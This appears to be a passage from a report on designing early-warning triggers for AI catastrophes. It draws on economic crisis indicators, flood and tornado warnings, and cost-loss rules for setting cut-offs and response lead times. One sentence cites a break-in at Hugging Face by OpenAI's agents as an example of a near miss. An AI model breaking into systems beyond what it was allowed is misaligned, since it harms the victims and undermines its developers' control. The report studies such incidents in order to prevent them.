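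Edison's attempt to reproduce the original results on the same 20 countries shows that such scores can change when someone else recalculates them. In the original study, 13 of the 14 indicators signalled before at least half of the crises, but in the replication only seven did. The top three indicators were the same. Edison suspects that revisions to the official data and small differences in processing caused the gap, and mentions that two other economists also had trouble matching the original figures. The system often missed crises or gave false alarms, but Edison still recommends it as a supplement to ordinary economic surveillance.

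### How a wide window flatters an indicator

A window of 24 months gives an indicator 24 chances to be right about each crisis. An alarm that goes off at random in 10% of months would go off at least once in 92% of such windows (1 − 0.9^24), so it would score very well on the share of crises with a warning.

Something like this probably explains one of the odder results in *Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000), which applied the signals method to 29 banking crises. The gap between domestic and foreign interest rates signalled before all of them, but its noise-to-signal ratio was 0.73, and a signal raised the chance of a crisis only from about 12% to 16%.

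Drehmann and Juselius (2012) scored GDP growth as a predictor of banking crises in two ways in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, an unfinished draft from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). When they counted a signal as correct if a crisis came at any time in the next five years, GDP growth had an AUC of at least 0.75. When they scored each quarter before the crisis separately, almost all of its predictive power disappeared. They called the first result an artefact of the five-year window.

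A wide window also treats a warning that came a year ahead the same as one that came a month ahead, as Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) point out in *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System*. If the response takes six months, only the earlier warning should count as a hit. Counting only the warnings that leave enough time to act, and checking the score at each lead time, fixes both problems.

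### The record on banking crises

Drehmann and Juselius (2014), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, built their tests around what a banking supervisor needs. They scored ten indicators on 26 economies, with data from 1980 onwards. A supervisor who expects a crisis can order banks to hold more capital, but banks have a year to comply, and the data that prompt the order are some months old. A warning therefore had to come at least six quarters before the crisis. It also had to come no more than five years before, since extra capital is expensive and support for the policy can fade if no crisis follows.

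They also wanted stable signals. Yildirim and Sanyal (2022), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Early Warning Indicators*, explain that this means an indicator's AUC should not fall as the crisis approaches. Otherwise a supervisor might tighten the rules, see the reading improve, and relax them just before the banks fail.

Two indicators did best. The credit-to-GDP gap measures how far private debt, as a share of national income, has risen above its long-run trend. The debt service ratio is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments. *Aggregate debt servicing and the limit on private credit* (Drehmann, Juselius and Quincy, 2024) reports that the credit gap had an AUC between 0.80 and 0.85 throughout the five years before a crisis. The debt service ratio had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.91 between ten and six quarters before a crisis, and about 0.94 in the final year, when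 it was probably too late to do much. For comparison, the paper cites an AUC of around 0.8 for a widely used blood test for prostate cancer.

The debt service ratio has performed less well on other data. Across ten countries from 1920 to 2023, Drehmann and colleagues found an AUC of 0.79 one year before a crisis, but only 0.67 for the years between the world wars. The older figures depend on rough estimates of how long loans lasted, so poor measurement may explain some of the drop. Still, it would be unwise to expect an AUC of 0.94 for future crises. The credit gap is the best single indicator in rich countries, but Yildirim and Sanyal describe a study of 36 emerging economies in which simple credit growth gave better warnings.

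*Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, 2018) then chose the cut-offs with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that gave a warning before at least two thirds of crises. The two-thirds requirement prevents the ratio from favouring an indicator that hardly ever signals. Multiplying the paper's ratios by its hit rates gives the false-alarm rates in the last column.

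| Indicator | Crises with a warning in the three years before | Quiet quarters with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 24 of 30 (80%) | 21% |
| Growth of borrowing from abroad | 21 of 29 (72%) | 20% |
| Debt service ratio, all private borrowers | 19 of 28 (68%) | 15% |
| Debt service ratio, households only | 13 of 19 (68%) | 13% |

Aldasoro and colleagues describe the household result as roughly one false call for every five correct ones, but this ratio mixes units, because they count hits by crisis and false alarms by quarter. In 100 quiet quarters, or 25 years, the household warning would be on for about 13 quarters. A country in the 2012 draft's sample had about one crisis in that time. A supervisor would therefore face more than three years of false alarms for each crisis, and would still get no warning of about a third of crises.

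The three-year window also makes the hit rates hard to interpret. An alarm that went off at random in 21% of quarters would go off at least once in 94% of three-year windows, which is higher than the credit gap's 80%. The credit gap is still much better than chance, because it stays high or low for years and so doesn't get 12 separate chances to signal each crisis. Its quarter-by-quarter score is better evidence. Aldasoro and colleagues found an AUC between 0.75 and 0.81 at every distance up to three years before a crisis. The property price gap, which measures how far property prices are above trend, fails this check. Its AUC peaks at 0.72 two years before a crisis and then falls to 0.43, because property prices often start to drop before the banks get into trouble.

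The scores also depend on the warning window and on which crises are counted. Many of the credit gap's false alarms came five to seven years before a real crisis. They count as false because they fell outside the window, though a supervisor might have found them useful. Aldasoro and colleagues also left out crises that a country imported from abroad, such as Switzerland's in 2008. This is reasonable for testing whether domestic lending booms lead to crises, but a supervisor who wants to know how often a crisis will come as a surprise should expect a lower hit rate than the table gives.

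### Rare events

An indicator with good hit and false-alarm rates can still be wrong most of the times it gives a warning. At the four-metre cut-off, the river town had 8 correct warnings and 19 false alarms, so a warning was right 8 times in 27, or 30% of the time. Floods came in 5% of weeks. Now suppose a drier town has the same gauge with the same hit rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 10%, but floods come in only 1% of weeks. In 1,000 weeks it has 10 floods and 990 quiet weeks, which produce 8 correct warnings and 99 false alarms. A warning is right 7% of the time. In general, with a hit rate h, a false-alarm rate f and a base rate b,

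chance that a warning is right = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

To get back to 30%, the drier town would need to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to just under 2%.

Reinhart and colleagues' results show the same effect in real data. The real exchange rate was their best monthly indicator for both currency and banking crises. A signal raised the chance of a currency crisis from a base rate of about 27% to 62%, but it raised the chance of a banking crisis only from about 10% to 24%. The indicator was also noisier for banking crises, but if it had been as accurate as it was for currency crises, a signal would still have raised the chance only to about 33%.

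AI catastrophes presumably happen in far fewer than 1% of weeks, so a developer should expect almost every warning to be a false alarm, even with an excellent indicator. A warning that raises the probability of danger from 1% to 7% may still justify a week of extra testing, though it is much less likely to justify a year's halt, depending on how much harm each mistake would do. A developer who promises that a warning means danger will soon lose people's trust, because most warnings will turn out to be false.

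### Few events

A perfect record can also mean little when it is short. Suppose an indicator gave a warning before all five events on record. If its true hit rate were 55%, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting five out of five (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). So at the usual 95% confidence level, the record shows only that the true hit rate is at least 55%. Ten out of ten would raise this lower bound to 74%. Showing a hit rate of at least 90% would take 29 events without a miss.

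That is about as many banking crises as the BIS has for its best-covered indicator. The credit gap's 24 out of 30 gives a lower bound of about 64%, but this assumes that the crises were independent, and they weren't. Of the 19 crises for which Aldasoro and colleagues had data on all their indicators, 12 belonged to the financial crisis that began in 2007. An indicator that happened to be high in many countries that year is counted as right 12 times for what may be one success.

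Quiet periods far outnumber crises, but they provide less evidence about the false-alarm rate than their number suggests. One long lending boom can produce false alarms for twenty quarters in a row, and those quarters are not independent of one another.

Trying many indicators makes a short record even less reliable. If 20 useless indicators each had a 50% chance of giving a warning before any given event, there is a 47% chance that at least one would give a warning before all five of five events. Publishing only that indicator's results would make it look useful. Fixing the indicator and cut-off first, then scoring them on later events, protects against this. Edison did so by fitting the system to data up to April 1995 and checking it against the crises of 1997 and after. The system anticipated some of them fairly well.

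### Dangers that have not happened yet

No catastrophic AI-assisted attack is on record, so a developer cannot calculate an indicator's hit rate for one and has to use a substitute. It can still measure part of the false-alarm rate by checking how often the indicator would have triggered a warning over the past few years. However, a year without an attack is poor evidence that a warning was false if safeguards prevented the attack.

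One substitute is a capability milestone, such as the first time a model reaches a certain score on a hacking benchmark. Milestones can be dated, and many have already been reached. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran a backtest in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which means they made forecasts using only data available at an earlier date and compared them with what happened. They sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted their formulas to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted them to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. They repeated this for six benchmarks and scored the forecasts only on the best models of their time.

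Some of the methods predicted a model's benchmark score directly from its release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, then used that to predict the score. The measure was either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or PC-1, a single number that captures most of the variation between models across many benchmarks. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, with large errors weighted more heavily.

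| Step in between | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

An error of 8 to 10 points in the score is small enough to be useful, but setting a trigger requires knowing the error in time. A 10-point error amounts to two months if benchmark scores are rising by 5 points a month, and ten months if they are rising by 1 point a month. A developer could test the timing more directly by choosing a milestone in advance, going back through the record month by month, and giving a warning whenever the forecast put the milestone less than six months away. This would produce hits, misses and false alarms like those of the river gauge.

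Some of the backtest's test periods were as short as two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence on how the forecasts perform over longer ones. The forecasts also become much less certain as they look further ahead. In early 2025 they estimated that AI agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026. Their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for timing a response that takes a year.

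The date of a milestone also depends on how hard people try to get the best out of a model. With a simple set of tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, while the best public system built around the same model solved 62%. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 90% around March 2026 with the better systems and in January 2028 with the simple tools. The definition of the milestone therefore has to specify the level of effort, or a forecast that is correct for one level could be scored as nearly two years off.

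Their most accurate method uses a model's release date as a stand-in for growing compute and better algorithms, which works as long as these keep improving at their old pace. Nearly all their data came from models that had improved mainly through pretraining, and they warned that reasoning models like o1 might break the pattern. A backtest can't detect a break that comes after its data end, so adding more recent data helps only with breaks that have already happened.

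Even perfect forecasts of benchmark scores would not show how the scores relate to harm. Currency and banking crises are closely related and often hit the same countries, yet an indicator's score for one was an unreliable guide to its score for the other. In Reinhart and colleagues' results, the real exchange rate ranked first for both, but the ratio of a country's money supply to its foreign reserves ranked fourth for currency crises and only ninth for banking crises. Bank deposits were of some use for predicting banking crises and worse than chance for currency crises. A hacking benchmark and a real attack on a power grid may well be less closely related than these two kinds of crisis.

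Near misses are more like actual disasters. Currency researchers in effect already count them, since Edison's definition of a crisis includes failed attacks on a currency, in which the central bank kept the exchange rate but spent a large part of its reserves. For AI, the list might include the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, or a test in which a model completed every step of an attack except the last. If an indicator rose before most of these cases, a developer has some evidence that it will rise before a disaster that begins in the same way.

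Evidence from near misses doesn't cover the final step, from near miss to disaster. Something stopped each near miss from becoming a disaster, and the cases that matter most are those that nothing would stop. The count also depends on monitoring. A company that improves its monitoring will find more near misses even if its models haven't changed, and one that monitors badly will find few. Developers would need to agree on what counts as a near miss before they start collecting them, since they might otherwise be tempted to add a case after noticing that a favourite indicator had predicted it.

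When there have been no events, the base rate can only come from expert judgement. An indicator with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% multiplies the odds of the event by eight, whatever they were before. After a warning, an expert who thought the chance was 1% should move to 7%, one who thought 5% should move to 30%, and one who thought 20% should move to 67%. The three will still disagree about the response much as they did before the warning, and a better indicator would narrow the gap only slowly.

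A developer can check experts' forecasts on questions that resolve soon. Each quarter, it can ask them for the probability that a model will reach a given milestone by a given date, record the answers, and see whether the things they called 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. This catches overconfidence and keeps people from misremembering afterwards that they had expected the result. But this is a poor test of forecasts about rare events. If an expert says 1% in each of 100 forecasts, about one of the events will happen if 1% is right, and about five if the true probability is 5%. For a once-in-a-century catastrophe that is forecast once a year, telling these two cases apart would take about a century.

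## Setting the cut-off by the costs of missed warnings and false alarms

How likely an event has to be before a warning is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed warning and a false alarm would each do. Once someone has estimated both harms numerically, they can find the best cut-off with a short calculation.

### The rule

Suppose the river town's duty engineer thinks there is a probability p of a flood tonight. If the engineer sends out the crews and no flood comes, the town has wasted their wages and a night's sleep. Call this cost C. If the engineer does nothing and the flood comes, the town ends up worse off, by an amount L, than it would have been with the barriers up. On average, a warning wastes (1 − p) × C and silence loses p × L. The engineer should warn when the second figure is larger, which works out as

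warn when p > C / (C + L)

If a false alarm costs £10,000 and a missed flood costs £190,000 more than responding would have, the engineer should warn whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%.

People tend to overestimate L when the event is frightening, because they think of the whole disaster. L is only the harm that the response would have prevented, minus the cost of the response. If a flood would do £1 million of damage, and using the town's barriers would cost £10,000 and prevent a fifth of that damage, L is £200,000 minus £10,000, or £190,000.

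Weather forecasters use a version of this rule called the cost-loss model. Protection costs K whether or not the bad weather comes, and prevents a loss of D if it does. The user should protect when p > K/D. For the town, that threshold is £10,000 / £200,000, or 5% again. The two rules agree because a false alarm wastes K, so C = K, while a miss loses D but saves K, so L = D − K. This means C + L = D. A user who mixes the two versions and divides K by K + D will warn too readily. The error is tiny when D is much larger than K, but if protection costs half of what it saves, the correct threshold is 50% and the mixed one is 33%.

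The engineer usually has a gauge reading and not a probability. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar, restates the rule for readings. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given reading is before an event than in a quiet period. Multiplying the odds of the event before the reading by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. If b is the base rate, the rule becomes

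warn when likelihood ratio > (C / L) × (1 − b) / b

A rarer event raises the right-hand side, so the engineer needs a more striking reading before giving a warning. A costlier miss lowers it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer measures an indicator every month. The readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is 1.5 in the month before an event and 0 in all other months. Events follow 5% of months. A false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed warning costs 20.

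For these two distributions, the likelihood ratio of a reading x is e^(1.5x − 1.125). The rule is to warn when this ratio is above (1/20) × (0.95/0.05) = 0.95. Taking logarithms gives a cut-off of (1.125 + ln 0.95) / 1.5, or about 0.72. The developer would then catch 78% of events and give a false alarm in 24% of quiet months. The table shows how the answer changes with the cost of a miss.

| Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | Warn when the chance is above | Best cut-off | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of warnings that are false |
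|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.71 | 11% | 0.3% | 36% |
| 5 | 17% | 1.64 | 44% | 5% | 68% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.72 | 78% | 24% | 85% |
| 100 | 1.0% | −0.36 | 97% | 64% | 93% |

When a missed warning costs 100, the cut-off falls below the average reading for a quiet month, and the developer is on alert about two thirds of the time.

When a miss costs 20 units, about 85% of the warnings are false, but the trigger is still worth using. Missed events and false alarms together cost the developer an average of 0.44 units a month, compared with 1 unit for never warning and 0.95 for staying on alert permanently. A developer embarrassed by the false alarms might raise the cut-off to 2.71, so as to warn only when an event is more likely than not. Only about a third of the warnings would then be false, but the developer would miss 89% of the events, and the average cost would double to 0.89 units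 a month.

A reading exactly at the cut-off of 0.72 has a 95% chance of being a false alarm. The developer should warn anyway, because catching one event makes up for 20 false alarms. Higher readings are more reliable, so 15% of warnings overall are right. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports a similar record for tornado warnings in the United States, where about 75% are false. We can't tell from this figure alone whether forecasters warn too often.

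The rule provides a simple check on the cut-off. Each warning should have at least a C/(C + L) chance of being right, so the overall share that turn out to be right should be higher than that. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and fewer than one warning in 21 turns out to be right over a long period, the cut-off is too low.

### Loss functions and usefulness

Economists who design warnings for central banks write the two costs into what they call a loss function, and then look for the indicator and cut-off that make the loss as small as possible. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, did this for booms in share and property prices in 18 rich countries between 1970 and 2007. They counted a boom as costly if, over the three years after it, the economy grew at least three percentage points less than its potential.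 An indicator was right if it signalled within the six quarters before such a boom began. Their loss function is

loss = θ × (share of pre-boom quarters with no signal) + (1 − θ) × (share of quiet quarters with a signal)

The weight θ, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the central banker minds missing a boom compared with raising a false alarm.

A central banker who ignores the indicator can either never warn, which produces a loss of θ (the weight on missed warnings), or always warn, which produces a loss of 1 − θ (the weight on false alarms). Alessi and Detken define an indicator's usefulness as the smaller of these two losses minus the loss from using the indicator. Requiring usefulness above zero is stricter than requiring a noise-to-signal ratio below 1, because an indicator can have a ratio below 1 and still make so many mistakes that the banker would do better without it. The two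 best of the 89 indicators they tried measured how far worldwide private credit and a narrow measure of the worldwide money supply had risen above trend. Even these were useful only to a central banker who gave missed warnings and false alarms fairly similar weights.

Alessi and Detken believed that central bankers mind false alarms more than missed warnings, but thought the 2008 crisis might have changed that. A central banker who misses a boom can soften the crash with low interest rates and emergency lending, but one who ends a boom on a false alarm faces an angry public. Even acting on a correct warning may bring criticism, because nobody sees the crash that the policy prevented. The people who set a trigger may therefore choose a higher cut-off than the public would want, which is one reason to make them state openly how they weigh missed warnings against false alarms.

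The weight θ is hard to interpret because it applies to rates, and quiet quarters are far more numerous than pre-boom ones. A later version of the loss function, by the economist Peter Sarlin, multiplies each rate by how common that kind of period is:

loss = μ × b × (share of pre-event periods missed) + (1 − μ) × (1 − b) × (false-alarm rate)

Here μ compares one missed period with one false alarm, so it equals L/(C + L) in the notation of the rule. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, prove that the best policy in the long run is to warn when the probability of a crisis exceeds 1 − μ, which is again C/(C + L).

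The choice between the two versions matters a lot in practice. In the worked example, a developer who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm has a μ of 0.95, but the θ that leads to the same cut-off is only 0.51. Anyone who read "0.51" in a policy document would think its writers minded the two mistakes about equally. In *Reducing Model Risk in Early Warning Systems for Banking Crises*, Coudert and Idier set their weight "arbitrarily" at 0.5 before testing other values. Their weight applies to rates, as Alessi and Detken's does, so with a base rate of 5% this neutral-looking choice would mean that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

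Alessi and Detken (2014), replying to Sarlin in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, object that the newer version is hard to use for policy because small changes in the weight can change the result a great deal. This happens in the worked example, where raising μ from 0.95 to 0.99 moves the best cut-off from 0.75 to −0.35. That change in μ looks small, but it means treating a miss as being as bad as 99 false alarms instead of 19. A committee can avoid confusion over μ by writing down the ratio itself, as in "we would accept up to 20 false alarms to prevent one miss."

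*Predicting Distress in European Banks* (Betz, Oprică and colleagues, 2013) applied Sarlin's version to 546 European banks. It reports relative usefulness, the share of a perfect warning system's benefit that the real system achieves. The main model was nearly useless to a supervisor who considered misses only slightly worse than false alarms.

| Weight on misses (μ) | One miss is as bad as | Relative usefulness |
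|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 false alarms | 2% |
| 0.7 | 2.3 false alarms | 12% |
| 0.8 | 4 false alarms | 23% |
| 0.9 | 9 false alarms | 37% |

Only about 7% of the observations came before a bank got into trouble, so a supervisor who gives little weight to misses would do almost as well by never warning. Betz and colleagues consider a high weight reasonable because their warning leads only to a closer review of the bank. If the review finds nothing wrong, the supervisor loses some staff time but no credibility. A developer who uses an easily measured indicator to decide when to run a full evaluation is in much the same position. Betz and colleagues also give more weight to missing a large bank than a small one. A developer could similarly give more weight to missing a dangerous ability in a model with a hundred million users than in one that only a few employees can use.

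### Fixing the cut-off before looking at the data

An economist can get from a loss function to a cut-off in two ways. The first is to try every cut-off on past data and keep the one with the smallest loss, which was the usual practice when Sarlin and von Schweinitz wrote. The second is to fit a model that turns readings into probabilities, and warn whenever the probability exceeds C/(C + L). With unlimited data, the two methods would give the same answer.

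With limited data, the search partly fits the cut-off to chance patterns. Sarlin and von Schweinitz showed this by running the search on simulated events unrelated to the indicators. The true usefulness was zero, but the search found a usefulness of 0.03 with 100 observations and 0.0018 with 10,000. The best cut-off also changes every time new data arrive, so a supervisor may start or stop warning when nothing about the banks has changed.

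They then simulated events that did depend on one of the indicators, chose cut-offs on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Cut-offs fixed in advance by the costs did better on average in the second half, because a searched cut-off that turned out badly tended to do much worse than the fixed one. However, the fixed cut-offs did better in only slightly more than half of the trials, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

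This advantage is modest, but AI developers have even less data than economists, so they have a stronger case for fixing the cut-off in advance. Doing so requires believable probabilities, though, because the proof assumes that the model's probabilities are right on average. For an AI catastrophe, those probabilities have to come largely from expert judgement. If the experts' estimates are all three times too high, a correct threshold of 5% will produce warnings at a true probability of under 2%.

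### When people disagree about the costs

The cost estimates are the weakest part of the calculation for AI. A company, its competitors and the people living near a power station are unlikely to agree on the cost of a missed warning, and some will refuse to put a price on lives.

A committee may find it easier to agree on a minimum hit rate, and then use the indicator and cut-off that achieve it with the fewest false alarms. The BIS study of banking crises used a similar rule, requiring a warning before at least two thirds of crises. A committee that chooses a hit rate has still given a miss some weight relative to a false alarm, even if nobody has stated it. The weights in the worked example are as follows.

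| Minimum hit rate | Cut-off | False-alarm rate | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.66 | 26% | 22 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 41% | 42 |
| 95% | −0.14 | 56% | 73 |
| 99% | −0.83 | 80% | 202 |

Raising the hit rate from 90% to 99% nearly doubles the false alarms. A committee should look at the last column before it votes. The number of false alarms treated as equal to one miss also depends on the base rate. If events were ten times rarer, a 90% hit rate would have the same false-alarm rate, but choosing it would imply that one miss is as bad as more than 400 false alarms. A minimum hit rate that suits one danger may therefore be far too strict for a rarer one.

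Another approach is to accept the disagreement and test how much it matters. Suppose one group in the worked example puts the cost of a miss at 20 and wants a cut-off of 0.72, while another puts it at 100 and wants −0.36. If the developer uses 0.72 and the second group is right, the average cost is 71% higher than with the ideal cut-off. If the developer uses −0.36 and the first group is right, it is 45% higher. With a cut-off of about 0.17, it is only 14% higher, whichever group is right. The average cost changes slowly near the best cut-off, so a compromise is often nearly as good as the ideal.

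Compromise works less well when the groups' estimates are further apart. If one group estimates 20 and the other 2,000, then by one group's estimate even the best compromise leads to losses about 75% higher than its ideal cut-off would. The committee would then do better to find out why the estimates differ. One group may be thinking of a catastrophe that the response would prevent, and the other of one that would probably happen anyway.

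A range of costs can also help to choose the indicator. Alessi, Detken and Oprică recommend measures such as the partial AUC, the area under only the part of the ROC curve that matches realistic preferences, in *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises*. If everyone on a committee agrees that a miss is at least 20 times as bad as a false alarm, they can ignore the part of the curve that shows an indicator's performance at very strict cut-offs.

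### Catastrophic misses and costly pauses

The cost-loss rule seems to strongly support very sensitive triggers for AI. Suppose a pause of a few months would cost a developer $2 billion, and an attack would do $100 billion of damage, the level at which Karnofsky considers a threat clearly worth a trigger. If the pause would certainly prevent the attack, the developer should pause under this rule whenever the chance of an attack is above 2%. For a catastrophe that killed a million people, the threshold would be far lower. A mistaken pause is also reversible, unlike a mass killing. On this view, a developer whose trigger has never given a false alarm has probably set it too high.

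Bank supervisors reason similarly. Betz and colleagues cite research that puts the average loss of output in past banking crises at 20 to 25% of a year's GDP. A supervisor can justify many unnecessary reviews to avoid a loss that large.

The usual reply is that a pause does much more harm than a review. It delays useful products and research along with the dangerous ones, and may let a less careful competitor take the lead. Anthropic gave the competitor argument when it dropped its promise to pause alone. If that argument is right, a false alarm wastes money and also raises the chance of a catastrophe, and the developer has to include that added risk in C.

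By the same argument, L is smaller, because a competitor's model might make the attack possible even while the developer pauses. If a pause that costs one company $2 billion would prevent only a tenth of the $100 billion in expected damage, L falls to $10 billion and the threshold rises from 2% to 20%. A pause that binds every developer might cost more but would prevent more of the harm, so its threshold could be lower. Much of the dispute over sensitive triggers is therefore about how well the response would work, which can't be settled with more data on the indicator.

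The reply is much weaker when the response is cheap. If an extra evaluation costs $2 million and would give the developer the same chance to prevent $10 billion of damage, it is worth running once the probability reaches 0.02%. A developer should calculate a separate cut-off for each response, because no single one can suit both an evaluation and a pause. This leads to responses in stages.

A trigger adds little when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad in the worked example, the best cut-off is about −1.9 and the developer is on alert in 97% of quiet months. Taking readings then reduces the expected loss by only about 1% compared with keeping the protection on permanently. That is a good reason to install a safeguard such as better security now and leave it on. A permanent pause, however, means not developing the model at all, so someone who thinks a miss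 is that bad is arguing for a standing halt and should make that case directly.

### Lost trust

The calculation so far assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, but people who have responded to several false alarms may ignore the next warning. The simplest way to allow for this is to add the damage to future warnings to C. Suppose each false alarm in the worked example does 1 unit of this damage as well as wasting 1 unit, so that C rises from 1 to 2. If the loss from a miss stays at 20, the best cut-off rises from 0.72 to 1.18 and the hit rate falls from 78% to 63%.

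A missed warning can also reduce trust. Lim and colleagues describe research in which false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered people's trust in the US National Weather Service. If lost trust doubles the harm from both mistakes, the ratio between them stays the same and so does the cut-off. The cut-off changes only if lost trust increases the harm from one mistake by a larger proportion than the other, so a developer who worries that false alarms will damage its credibility should also consider how much a disaster without a warning would damage it.

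The best-known evidence that false alarms kill people comes from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different shares of false warnings, adjusting for other differences such as tornado strength. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The result held when they measured the share over different areas and periods. They also estimate that a fall in the national share over those years reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

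They found that false alarms and the length of warning had effects of about equal size. They infer that the Weather Service could not have saved lives by moving its cut-off in either direction, because the gain on one side would have cancelled the loss on the other. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have since raised the cut-off, requiring stronger evidence before they warn. This has reduced false alarms but, with no improvement in skill, they also miss more tornadoes. Simmons told the newspaper that the change had merit.

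The study measured deaths, not behaviour, so it can't show that people died because they ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Later researchers asked people what they did, with mixed results.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of severe weather in their area. In counties with a larger share of false warnings, people were less likely to have taken shelter or otherwise protected themselves. But the interviewees had little idea how often their warnings were false. About 65% rated false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. The true share did not predict their ratings after controlling for other factors. Experience may still have made them less responsive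 without their noticing, or the counties may have differed in some way the survey didn't measure. Trainor and colleagues urge caution, and note that most earlier research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods had found no cry-wolf effect.

Lim and colleagues found no such effect either in a 2016 survey of about 4,000 people in twelve south-eastern states. The share of false warnings in a person's county did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, 58% expected to be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% expected to second-guess it. People usually felt relief and gratitude, with no increase in anger.

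This is weaker evidence against a cry-wolf effect than it may seem. People were reporting their own behaviour, and most of us like to think we listen to warnings. The share of warnings that were false also varied too little between counties for a good test. It averaged 87 or 88%, and for about 30% of the people surveyed, every local warning in the previous five years had been false. Hardly anyone had experienced a low share of false alarms, so we can't learn much from the survey about its effect.

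People may also tire of warnings simply because there are so many. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 alerts sent to Ukrainians' phones. An earlier version, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, reports that people moved quickly to shelter at first but responded less as the war went on. The accuracy of the alerts did not explain the decline, which was worst where people had lived longest under a state of emergency. The researchers estimate that a sustained response would have prevented another 8 to 15% of the civilian casualties in the later months. The decline was partly reversible. Van Dijcke says in University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023) that people responded much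 more strongly on days when the government made special announcements about the war.

If a lower cut-off leads enough people to ignore warnings, a higher one can become the better choice. Suppose that in the worked example 90% of people act on warnings when the cut-off is 0.72, but only 60% do when it is −0.36. The higher cut-off catches 78% of events and protects people in 71% of all events, while the lower one catches 97% but protects people in only 58%. The lower cut-off would leave people less safe and disturb them far more often. It would protect as many people as the higher one only if about 73% of them kept responding.

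The tornado studies don't suggest a fall that large. Moving to the lower cut-off raises the share of false warnings from 85% to 93%. If the strongest effect that Trainor and colleagues found for sheltering applied here, the response would fall from 90% to about 86%, and the lower cut-off would still protect more people. But it would also put people on alert in 66% of months instead of 26%, and experience in Ukraine suggests that constant alerts may wear people down more than false ones do. A developer who expects a sensitive trigger to be on most of the time should therefore worry more about fatigue than the tornado studies alone suggest.

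None of this evidence comes from AI companies, where the people who must act are a few executives, security staff and officials. They may be more patient with false alarms than householders because responding is their job, or less patient because each response means giving up a product launch. A developer can find out by recording, after every warning, who was supposed to act, who did, and how long they took. If the response rate starts to fall, the developer can recalculate the cut-off using the recorded rate instead of the 90%.

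## Leaving enough time to respond

A well-chosen cut-off is useless if the warning comes too late to act on. The river town usually has nine hours between a high reading and a flood, and its barriers take six hours to put up, which leaves three hours to notice the reading and call out the crews. If the duty engineer reads the gauge only once every four hours, the river could pass four metres just after one reading and go unnoticed until the next. If the engineer then takes half an hour to confirm the reading and call out the crews, the barriers will be ready ten and a half hours after the river passed the mark, an hour and a half after the streets flooded.

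### Adding up the time

If the lead time starts when the indicator passes the cut-off, a trigger is reliable only if

lead time > interval between tests + time to decide + response time

A developer might test its models every two months, take a month to check a worrying result and decide what to do, and need six months to build stronger security. It would then need to allow nine months in total.

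The first two parts are usually the easiest to shorten. Testing every two weeks would save this developer six weeks. Decisions can also be made much faster once people have agreed on who must be told about a problem. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the example of CRITIC, a system that the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The response itself is harder to speed up because a company can't quickly hire a security team or rebuild its network.

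### Why the average lead time misleads

Suppose an indicator passed its cut-off 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 and 24 months before ten past events. A nine-month response would have come too late for three of them, those with leads of 4, 6 and 8 months, even though the average lead was about 13 months. To be ready for nine of the ten, the developer would have to finish responding within six months.

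A long lead raises the average but doesn't make up for a short one. If the longest lead had been 60 months instead of 24, the average would rise to almost 17 months, but the nine-month response would still be too slow three times. The shortest lead on record isn't a safe limit either. If the next event comes about the same way as the previous ten, its lead has a 1 in 11 chance of being the shortest yet.

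### The record of the yield curve

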